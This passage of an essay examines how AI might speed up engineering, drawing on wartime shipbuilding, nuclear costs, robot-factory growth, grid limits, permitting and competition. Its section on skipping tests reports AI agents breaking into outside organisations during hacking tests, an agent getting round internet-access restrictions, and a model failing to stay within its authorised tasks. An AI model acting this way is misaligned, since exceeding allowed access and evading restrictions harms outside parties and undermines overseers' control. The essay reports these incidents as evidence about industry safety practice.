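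The ships also changed. Yards rewarded fast work, supervision was poor, and more than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Engineers later also blamed the steel, which became brittle in cold water, a weakness discovered largely because ships broke.

In 1997 Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the gains in Liberty ship production. The version he published later, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), makes the weaker claim that estimates of learning depend heavily on the investment data used, and that some of the gains came from sacrificing quality. Broader evidence suggests a larger role for experience. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examines a much larger collection of wartime products and attributes about half of the fall in costs to production experience and the other half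 to technical progress that would have happened anyway.

Some of the productivity gains attributed to experience may come from effort. Ilzetzki found in *Learning by Necessity* that productivity in wartime aircraft plants rose mostly where orders were largest relative to capacity. Managers there presumably looked harder for improvements because they had no other way to meet their orders. An AI could search for improvements in every plant all the time, including those under no pressure. Some gains that now come only in a crisis would then come earlier, and this is probably how AI could change learning curves most.

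### Nuclear plants that cost more each time

American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as more of them were built. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from data on 107 plants, which means that the cost multiplied by 2.15 with each doubling of total capacity. Official guidelines had assumed that costs would fall by several per cent per doubling once builders repeated a standard design. But costs rose for all four of the most common designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

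Builders may not have become worse with practice. Safety rules multiplied over the same years, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the estimate can't separate the effect of the rules from that of practice. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore broke down the costs of one standard plant between 1976 and 1987. Indirect expenses, including engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Interviews from the period suggest that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for another crew.

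The researchers then followed the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, until 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase directly to interference from safety procedures, and the rest to redesign and falling performance on site. One design improvement let air cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help, but it required the steel shell to stand on its own, which made the shell five times as thick.

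AI looks well suited to some of these problems. If better planning raised the productive share of the working day from 25% to 50%, the same crew would do twice as much work. Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled a site with automated construction and better management of deliveries. They estimated that the containment building would cost 34% less than in 2017, but still 30% more than in 1976.

Evidence so far is mixed for building most of a nuclear plant in factories, as supporters of new nuclear power often propose. The AP1000, a recent American design, used prefabricated steel modules for major structures, but productivity on site didn't improve. Workers still had to weld the modules together, run pipes and cables through them and check their quality. They also placed concrete at between an eighth and a thirteenth of the expected rate. In France, costs fell when the same firm built several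 plants of the same model, and costs in Japan stayed stable from 1980 to 2011. Ontario is now testing the idea with four small reactors. It has budgeted C$6.1 billion for the first, excluding shared facilities, and an average of about C$4.4 billion for each of the others. These figures are only plans, and American planners also once expected costs to fall.

If a country builds only one reactor a decade, an AI has very little to learn from. Design and site planning are limited by how much skilled thinking is available, and AI could supply a lot more of it, but building a steady series of similar plants also requires investors and a public willing to approve the next one.

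### Machines that build machines

If robots could build factories that make more robots, production would no longer depend on a limited human workforce. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect three stages after AI can do all intellectual work. AI would first direct human workers, which might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and with today's physical technology, robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Eventually, molecular-scale machines might reproduce themselves within days or weeks.

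Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robots from economic statistics. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much aluminium goes into aircraft, and what equipment each one owns. Binder assumes that AI can run robots as well as people run machines and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand while supplying each other with what they need, including robots.

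A simple example shows why the rate could be so high. Suppose $2 of factories and robots yields $1 of goods a year after replacing whatever wears out. An economy that turns all these goods into more factories and robots grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years. If it consumes four-fifths of the goods and reinvests the rest, it grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

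The robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

| Estimate | Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | Everything reinvested, no construction delays | about 1 year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
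| Binder | Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |
| Binder | Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | about 4 years, then about 2 |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robot factories | about 1 year |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Molecular machines | days or weeks |

The shortest doubling times for robots assume an economy that already has many robots and the industries to support them. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, total production therefore takes several years to double. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories for a time.

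In response to several objections, he argues that even much more expensive minerals would slow growth very little, because mining is only about 1% of output. He also argues that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Amdahl's law gives the same factor of 20, but here it limits how much a workforce can produce rather than how quickly it finishes a job. His argument also depends on the freed workers being able to learn the remaining task, which seems reasonable for cleaning a sensor but less so for a craft that takes ten years to master.

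Statistics for whole industries can also hide a narrow bottleneck. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The tables count these machines in dollars as part of an industry's equipment, which can double along with everything else, but to double them in practice, ASML's suppliers would have to learn to polish twice as many exceptionally smooth mirrors. The model also assumes new factories are as productive as existing ones, whereas Calship's first ship took 3.7 times as much labour as its last. On the other hand, Binder leaves out any improvements AI might make to 2017's methods. A doubling every year or two seems plausible for a mature robot economy, but the four years for electricity are a better guide to how it would begin.

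Epoch AI thinks that forecasts of this kind usually neglect how hard particular things are to build. It recommends defining one technology concretely and stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machines they control, then estimating the time or resources required. This is more demanding than a comparison with nature, such as noting that fruit flies can double their numbers in days. The fruit fly example proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but Epoch considers it weak evidence about what AI could build. This objection applies most directly to the molecular stage of *The Industrial Explosion*, which relies partly on comparisons with living things.

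The only public example of the method that Epoch could think of is also Binder's, a minimal solar power system that abundant robots could double within weeks. He estimates a doubling time of about four years for electricity across the whole economy, because existing industries would still have to acquire the robots that the purpose-built system already has. Using the first figure to forecast the second case would therefore produce an error of a factor of dozens. Epoch adds that such studies are better at showing that a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could take rockets into space, 41 years before one got there.

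People disagree about whether testing or design would limit progress on molecular machines. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler acknowledges that a long chain of developments is still needed, through several generations of materials and devices, but he expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast progress goes. He thinks existing software can easily model the machinery. Yudkowsky's remark about simulations that need an impossible amount of computation concerned the same technology, but may have referred to a different step. A finished machine with rigid parts could be easy to model even if the chemistry needed to make the first one is not. That chemistry would need laboratory work, and nobody has published a timetable for it that states its assumptions as precisely as Epoch asks.

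Robot factories are limited at first mainly by a shortage of machines, and later would be limited by the time it takes to build things. A generally capable AI could reduce both limits by designing factories from identical units, so that the first part of a factory can start making components for the rest before the whole is complete.

### Power, chips and grid connections

In an early example of these limits, companies building AI data centres have plenty of money and want to build quickly, but they have run short of electricity, memory chips and grid connections.

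PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, holds auctions to secure enough generation in advance. Its December 2025 auction, for the year from mid-2027, fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reliability target, even though the price reached the legal maximum. Growing demand from data centres was a major reason. High prices attract new power stations, but these also need equipment and a grid connection. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or about four years of output at the annual rate of 20 gigawatts it was aiming for in 2026.

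Getting a power project connected to the grid can take longer than building it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, compared with less than two for those completed in 2008. That time includes studying how each project would affect the grid and building new lines and transformers. AI could probably do the studies in a small fraction of the time, but the lines and transformers would still have to be built.

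Firms have found ways around the wait, as Drexler would predict. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. Residents complained about pollution, and environmental groups objected that the turbines had no permits. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025. xAI saved time partly by running turbines before it had official approval. Using turbines to avoid the wait also becomes harder for everyone once they are scarce.

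Some of the shortage comes from inflexible demand. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity is idle most of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption at the busiest times, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. An AI data centre can pause some of its work, and software can select which work to pause, so better planning reduces the need for new construction.

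The supply of memory chips is less flexible. SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Another, Micron, announced a large factory in New York State in October 2022. It broke ground in January 2026, after environmental reviews, and expects the first chips around 2030. Manufacturers also hesitate to build because past shortages have ended in gluts that cost them a lot of money. AI could help design the factory and run it better, but a cautious board would need a very convincing forecast of demand in 2031 to change how much it invests.

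### Permission

The share of a large project's time spent on approval varies a great deal. The company behind the Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and began commercial operation in July 2023. Even if the regulator had approved the reactor in a day, the project would have taken about eleven years instead of fifteen, making it only about a third faster. Regulation also affected the construction that followed, so better rules might have saved more time than a faster licence alone.

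Governments have begun to shorten reviews. American environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The regulator's staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor planned by TerraPower in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. AI could help applicants and reviewers by drafting applications, finding omissions and checking calculations. This helps a lot when reviewers are short of time, but not when they are waiting for a season of wildlife surveys or an earthquake study of the site.

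Some people who refuse permission have read everything and still object. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky claims that output could already be twice as high if it were legal to build houses and hire people freely. He expects AI short of general intelligence to make more output possible without making it legal, while investors choose easier profits in less regulated businesses. He gives no calculation for the doubling, and there are good reasons for some of the rules. But the rest of his argument fits what has happened so far, since AI has spread much faster through programming than through housebuilding.

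Binder replies that regulations would slow an automated economy without stopping it. If one American state refuses the robots, firms will build in another, and a country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years. This argument is good for data centres and robot factories, which can go almost anywhere with land and power, but weaker for a railway, a dam or a power line, whose usefulness depends on where it is. The developers of SunZia, a power line of about 550 miles that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. They couldn't move the project to a friendlier state because it had to connect the wind to the customers. An AI could have compared thousands of routes in an afternoon and found the one with the fewest objections, but the developers would still have needed the consent of the people who lived along it.

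## What competition does to the prospect

A robot factory can move to a country that welcomes it, and a manufacturer that refuses to change can lose its customers to one that doesn't. Much of the optimism about AI and engineering rests on competition of this kind. Sceptics appeal to competition too, and they use the word for at least five separate arguments:

- Firms already compete to find better ways of scaling, so few easy gains remain.
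- If firms lacked minds, they would already be hiring the idle ones.
- Rivals will have AI as well, so nobody's lead will last.
- Some systems face opponents who improve just as fast.
- Rivalry tempts firms to skip tests and stops them agreeing on standards.

Some of these would slow engineering everywhere if they were right. Others would only change who profits from it.

### Whether firms have already found the easy gains

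If there were a much cheaper way to run a factory, somebody would probably have got rich by using it. Thousands of ambitious managers have already looked for one, and an AI would be looking in the same places. This argument is strongest in industries where badly run firms soon go bankrupt.

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, measured how thoroughly firms had adopted methods that any firm could already copy. They interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, including tracking performance and promoting people on merit. When different interviewers questioned different managers at the same firm, the scores largely agreed. Many firms were extremely badly managed, even in these rich and fairly open economies.

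Bloom and Van Reenen give several reasons why a good practice may spread slowly. Introducing it costs money, and managers may dislike the extra effort. Firms take time to hear about it. Some firms never change their founders' habits, so the practice spreads only as new firms take customers from them.

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, extended the survey to more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. Firms facing more competition were only slightly better managed. A rise of one standard deviation in competition, measured by profit margins, was associated with a rise of 0.06 standard deviations in management scores, or 0.11 when larger firms were given more weight. In the trial in Indian textile mills, improving management by one standard deviation raised productivity by about 10%, so a rise of 0.11 would increase it by around 1%.

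Competition looks more important in the 2007 estimates, where weak competition and family firms that hand control to the eldest son together accounted for about half of the tail of badly run firms. Both results can be right, since competition may remove the worst firms without improving the average one much. Neither result comes from an experiment, and the researchers developed their idea of good management with the consultancy McKinsey. But firms with high management scores were also more productive and more likely to survive.

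These surveys suggest that competition has not used up the easy gains, but the gains they reveal are modest. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top is almost twice as productive as one near the bottom, after allowing for equipment and other inputs. Bloom and colleagues attribute about 30% of such differences to management. Giving the weaker plant the stronger one's management would therefore raise its productivity by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). An AI that taught every firm the best existing practices would be very valuable, but a tenfold speed-up would need methods that nobody uses yet.

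Past competition is weaker evidence about improvements that were too expensive to look for, because it exhausts only the ideas that were worth the cost of looking. Suppose a factory owner can think of 1,000 small changes. Each has a 10% chance of saving $20,000 and costs $5,000 to work out and check. The expected saving from each is $2,000, so no sensible owner tries any of them, however fierce the competition. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the owner can try all 1,000 for $500,000 and expect to save $2 million. But if most of the $5,000 is the cost of stopping the production line for a trial, AI can't cut it by that much.

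### Idle minds and expert ones

Billions of people have general intelligence, and many are out of work or would do a task online for a few dollars an hour. If large projects were short of minds, firms would bid up these people's wages. Since firms mostly leave them idle, the argument goes, something else must be scarce, and artificial minds would be no more useful than the human ones.

A worker on a low wage can still be expensive to employ if their work needs correcting. Suppose a trainee asks for $4 an hour and does design work that is worth $15 an hour once corrected. If a senior engineer who costs $80 an hour needs a quarter of an hour to correct each hour of work, the correction costs $20, so the firm would lose money even if the trainee worked for nothing. An AI as good as the senior engineer would need much less correction, and a firm could copy it instead of training each new worker.

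Firms do bid for scarce expertise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Those offers are a better guide to the value of expert AI than the wages unemployed people would accept, though they also reflect what an employee might know about a rival's methods.

Speed is even harder to get by hiring. If a problem takes 10,000 hours of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, one engineer needs about five years, and adding a thousand more wouldn't shorten that. An AI that reasoned ten times as fast and ran around the clock would finish in about six weeks.

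The argument makes a sound point about quantity. A high salary shows what one more expert is worth today, but each of the next million would be worth less, because they would share the same machines, test rigs and customers. If a firm's output grew with the 0.3 power of its expert hours, ten times as many hours would about double output, and a hundred times as many would about quadruple it. The exponent is invented, but the pattern resembles what happened on GitHub, where AI tools raised commits far more than releases. Data centre companies have money and engineers but are still waiting for power and chips. Such shortages of other inputs would hold back a firm just as much if it had no competitors.

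### Whether a lead would last

So far, no company has kept its lead in AI for long. On the engineering jobs in *PLE*, for example, Google's newest model was not far behind Anthropic's. If that continues, customers can choose among several suppliers, and most of the gains will reach them through lower prices. But leads might not stay this short-lived once AI did the research and ran the factories.

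In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as each competitor needs less from anybody else. In *Total Nano Domination*, he compared today's industry with a future factory that could make almost anything, including copies of itself. Today, an engineer who makes a battery 50% better in the laboratory gets a news story, and often nothing more, because production needs new plants and suppliers. A country with the self-copying factory could put the battery into all its weapons within minutes.

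He didn't think that such factories alone would produce a single winner. A machine that makes 99% of its own parts still needs imports for the rest, such as chips. A country with a week's lead would also have to design and debug its weapons, which he thought would still be difficult once manufacturing was easy. AI worried him more, because it could do the designing. In one of his scenarios, simulated researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, so a lead of 50 minutes gives them nearly a year of extra work, which they can use to make themselves even faster.

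Hanson replied with *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay arguing that futurists exaggerate how self-sufficient future groups will be. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far ahead. He added that a fully automated factory could still buy its parts from other automated factories.

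Yudkowsky answered that sending data costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. This example is now dated, because people who use AI mostly send their questions to data centres full of specialised chips.

In a later essay, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody has a deep theory of why New York works, and its value comes from many details that depend on each other. A team of geniuses therefore couldn't design a city so good that everybody would move there, and he expects AI to improve in the same gradual way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can't copy a city, change one part and test both versions overnight, as they can with a mind.

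Present supply chains support Hanson's view. The companies that lead in AI depend on Dutch lithography machines and on chips that other firms make. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a podcast summary, points out that such inputs, along with the plants and trials needed to turn a discovery into a product, become more valuable as intelligence becomes cheap. But Yudkowsky was describing a time, not yet reached, when AI could replace much of this chain.

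### How a small lead could grow

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what happens if growth keeps getting faster. Suppose the leader's economy doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, and the doubling time keeps halving for a while. A rival follows the same path one year later. After eight years the leader has 9% more output than the rival. After 15 years it has twice as much, and less than a year after that it has nearly nine times as much, although the rival is still one year behind.

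Forethought concludes that the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. That outcome also depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. If the doubling time levels off at a year because factories take that long to build, a one-year lead only doubles the leader's output relative to its rivals'.

A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leads will last longer once AIs do the research, because no human employee will know secrets worth selling and no human spy will be able to join the team. That seems right about gossip and job-hopping, which have spread ideas through the industry. But theft could be worse, because someone who copies a trained model gets the whole workforce rather than part of what one engineer knows.

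Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs. The leader has better technology and uses it more widely. Both gaps may shrink as the rival imitates, but wide use also teaches the leader how to improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would otherwise shrink, the lead grows when

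β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Here β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly technology increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates at which the two gaps would fade on their own. If both rates are 20%, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

Of 4,000 simulations, about a fifth moved back towards parity, and about half gave the leader a hundredfold income advantage within 20 years. These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the rates Sytsma chose. He let the technology gap change by itself at any rate from −30% to +50% a year, all equally likely, so the leader's technology was already pulling away in about five runs out of eight before the other effects began. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations are therefore mainly a numerical version of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, since the results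 depend almost entirely on whether better AI makes the leader's AI improve faster than rivals can copy it.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai raises the possibility that a country could nationalise its economy and put everything under copies of one AI that serve its leaders. If copies with the same aims coordinate as easily as he expects, that country could outcompete those that refused to do the same. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could come second in AI and still win in industry.

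The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984, but it never did. Soviet planners lacked information and had to rely on managers with reasons to mislead them, and AI could reduce both problems. But the planners also had no rival firms at home to expose a bad decision. In the management surveys, competition helps partly by moving workers to better-managed firms. An American manufacturer with a management score one standard deviation higher employs about 268 more people, compared with 68 more in southern Europe, where competition is probably weaker. A single AI would have to run experiments to learn which of its methods to expand, and to drop the failures without a market forcing it to.

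### Opponents who adapt

Gravity doesn't study a bridge and look for its weakest beam, but a burglar studies a lock. Where a system has an intelligent opponent, better engineering on both sides can leave each where it started. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is

A / (A + D)

where A is the attacker's capability and D is the defender's. With an A of 1 and a D of 9, the chance is 10%. If AI makes both sides ten times as capable, it is still 10%.

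Computer security, the obvious example, need not be a stalemate between attackers and defenders. Each version of a program has a limited number of flaws, and the company that writes it can search for them before anyone else sees the code. If AI makes that search inexpensive, the company may find and fix nearly all of them, leaving attackers little to use. Mathematical proofs could rule out whole classes of flaw in the most important programs.

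Systems already in use are harder to protect. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw after it becomes public, and a factory needs 40 days to install the repair because it has to wait for a planned shutdown. The factory is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the factory's to 20, the factory installs the repair sooner but is exposed for 17 days. AI helps defenders most where they can update systems quickly, and a plant that runs for years without a shutdown may gain nothing.

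Military spending is a rough guide to how much of engineering is like this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put it at 2.5% of world output in 2024, and security staff, fraud detection and locks would add to that. The share could rise. Yudkowsky expected that many powerful actors, each able to attack the others, would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. But if the share rose from 5% of output to 25%, the portion left for everything else would shrink by about a fifth. If AI had meanwhile made the economy ten times as large, people would still have nearly eight times as much left over as before.

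The effort also isn't all wasted. Systems management came out of a missile race, and airlines, hospitals and banks would benefit from software that survives a determined attacker. The greater danger is that attackers have the advantage for a few years, while old equipment is still in place, and owners respond by disconnecting systems or refusing to let AI agents run them. That would slow deployment in power grids and factories, where much of the promised speed-up would have to happen.

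### Skipping the tests

Suppose two firms are about to launch competing products worth $10 billion in sales. If they launch together, they split the sales equally, but a firm that launches first gets $7 billion. Proper testing delays the launch and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 30% to 10%. A failure costs the firm $4 billion. The table shows one firm's expected profit in billions of dollars.

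| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Firm skips testing | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Each firm earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $3.8 billion each, when they could have earned $4.6 billion each if both had tested. Skipping the tests brings a firm $2 billion in sales but adds 20 percentage points to its chance of failure, so testing pays only if a failure would cost the firm more than $10 billion. Harm to other people doesn't enter the calculation unless courts or customers make the firm pay for it.

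Anthropic's safety policy changed in 2026 as the table would lead one to expect. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version of the policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A pause by one company might achieve little if a less careful rival took its place, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause.

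Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

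OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that same week, so a rival's progress did not prevent the pause. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

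These decisions rule out the simplest version of the argument, that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop. Public incidents probably increased the damage a company would suffer from another failure, which changes the numbers in the table. But most of the pauses followed a failure, and the earlier ones lasted only weeks. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because internal tests prompted it before any customer had the model.

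Companies could also avoid the outcome in the table by agreeing to test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for coordination on the pace of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. At the end of the month six companies, including Meta, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

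Hanson warned in 2008 that people can create a race by expecting one. A group that believes its rivals want total victory will stop sharing and put all its effort into winning, and the rivals will then have good reason to do the same. He also thought governments overestimate the value of being first. Yudkowsky objected that whether the winner takes all depends on the technology, not on how people talk about it. That question remains unsettled for AI in general, but many examples from ordinary engineering support Hanson.

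The de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers in 1952, years ahead of any other jet airliner. The authorities grounded it after the 1954 accidents, and an improved version entered airline service only in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, which went on to sell far more. De Havilland had tested the Comet but missed a fault that a better test would have revealed, and that fault lost the company its whole lead. A firm that uses AI to design faster and then tests less could lose time in the same way.

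### Common standards

Rivals also have reasons to hold out for their own designs, as the early container companies did. A firm with many customers may prefer an interface that makes it hard for them to leave, even if a shared one would make the whole industry more productive.

AI companies have sometimes done better than this. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules for connecting AI models to other software, and let anybody use it. OpenAI and Google announced support within months, although they competed with Anthropic for customers. Each gained more from making its models work with existing tools than it lost by adopting a rival's design.

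AI could also make the lack of a standard less of a problem. If two factories describe their parts differently, an agent can write a program in an afternoon to translate between them. But software can't connect railway tracks of different widths, so somebody must move the rails or reload the freight. Agreement therefore matters most for physical systems, where a late decision means replacing existing equipment.

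### What affects the total

Competition slows total progress when rivals cancel out each other's efforts, cause failures by rushing, or build incompatible equipment. None of these puts a fixed limit on progress. Liability, shared tests and enforceable agreements could reduce the losses from haste, but only if governments or the companies act before the race makes cooperation harder. Even without such measures, competition may speed up engineering more than it slows it, because it gives firms a reason to adopt better methods.

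A lead mostly decides who benefits. A hundredfold income gap could open up whether world output was growing quickly or slowly, and most people would care a great deal which side they were on. World output suffers when competitors keep their discoveries secret. If two blocs design the same turbine separately, AI may make the second design almost free, but the world still pays for two sets of test rigs and two factories, and each bloc has half as many turbines to learn from.

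## How large the overall speed-up could be

A new kind of power station is useful only after somebody has specified, designed, tested, licensed and built it, so an estimate of the overall speed-up must combine AI's effect on all of these stages. Suppose such a project takes ten years today, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. The table applies two sets of speed-ups to this project. All the numbers are illustrative guesses.

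| Stage | Years today | Cautious speed-up | Years left | Favourable speed-up | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Design | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Construction | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Whole project | 10 | about 2 | 4.9 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the cautious case, AI does the desk work quickly and runs more tests in parallel, but the regulator works no faster than before and construction speeds up only through better scheduling. In the favourable case, the project is still only four times as fast, even though data from similar designs replace many of the tests, better applications halve the time the regulator needs, and crews assemble parts that robots have made elsewhere.

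With several stages, Amdahl's law becomes

S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

where each f is a stage's share of the original time and each s is its speed-up. It is tempting to average the speed-ups instead. In the cautious case, the average weighted by time is 3.65, nearly twice the correct figure of 2.04, because a tenfold gain in design looks impressive but saves only 1.8 years.

In the cautious case, testing, approval and construction take 4.5 of the remaining 4.9 years. An AI that finished the requirements and design instantly would save only five more months, while doubling construction speed again would save a year.

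### What the sum leaves out

Projects can save time by overlapping stages. If the regulator reviewed the design while engineers tested it, the cautious project would take 3.9 years. Faster testing would then shorten the project only until testing took no longer than the review. Starting construction early could save more time, but it is riskier, as the builders of the Atlas missile found when colleagues kept changing components. Agents could reduce that risk by redrawing every affected part within hours of a change, but workers would still have to remove any concrete already poured in the wrong place.

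Engineers also sometimes have to repeat earlier stages of a project. If there were a 30% chance that tests revealed a flaw, and engineers then had to repeat the design and testing once, this would add an average of 1.5 years to the original project and about half a year to the cautious one. The overall speed-up would rise to about 2.3 if AI's designs had such a flaw only 10% of the time, and fall to about 1.9 if firms rushed and their designs had one 60% of the time.

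AI may also change the design so that a slow stage nearly disappears. Suppose it found a way to build the power station from units already tested in other projects and licensed by a regulator. Testing and approval might then take 0.3 years each and construction one year, bringing the whole project to two years. Testing would be shorter because there would be much less to test, even though each test took as long as before. Some projects can also be avoided altogether, which a formula for speeding up the stages doesn't include. For example, data centres can make a new power station unnecessary by pausing some of their work at the busiest hours.

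Finally, when projects are shorter, engineers can learn from more of them. If each power station took 2.5 years, a firm could finish four generations in the time one takes now. If each cost 20% less than the one before, the fourth would cost about half as much as the first.

### Weak links in the wider economy

A project needs all its stages, but an economy has more room to substitute one thing for another. Economists often describe this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use one in which total output Y depends on the output of many tasks:

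Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones or Garett Jones cited earlier) and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. A task with unlimited output then adds nothing to the sum in brackets, so the scarcer tasks determine the total. If every task but one had unlimited output, Y would equal the output of the remaining task.

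Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and the output of the other tasks stays the same. Total output then grows by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks that become unlimited | Total output if σ = 0.2 | Total output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +2% |
| 50% | +19% | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times |

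Software is about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), an account of an essay by Charles Jones. Free and unlimited software would therefore add very little to total output by itself. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, and output rises by 19%. That result corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between cognitive labour and other inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Such a forecast can therefore depend as much on the elasticity as on what AI can do.

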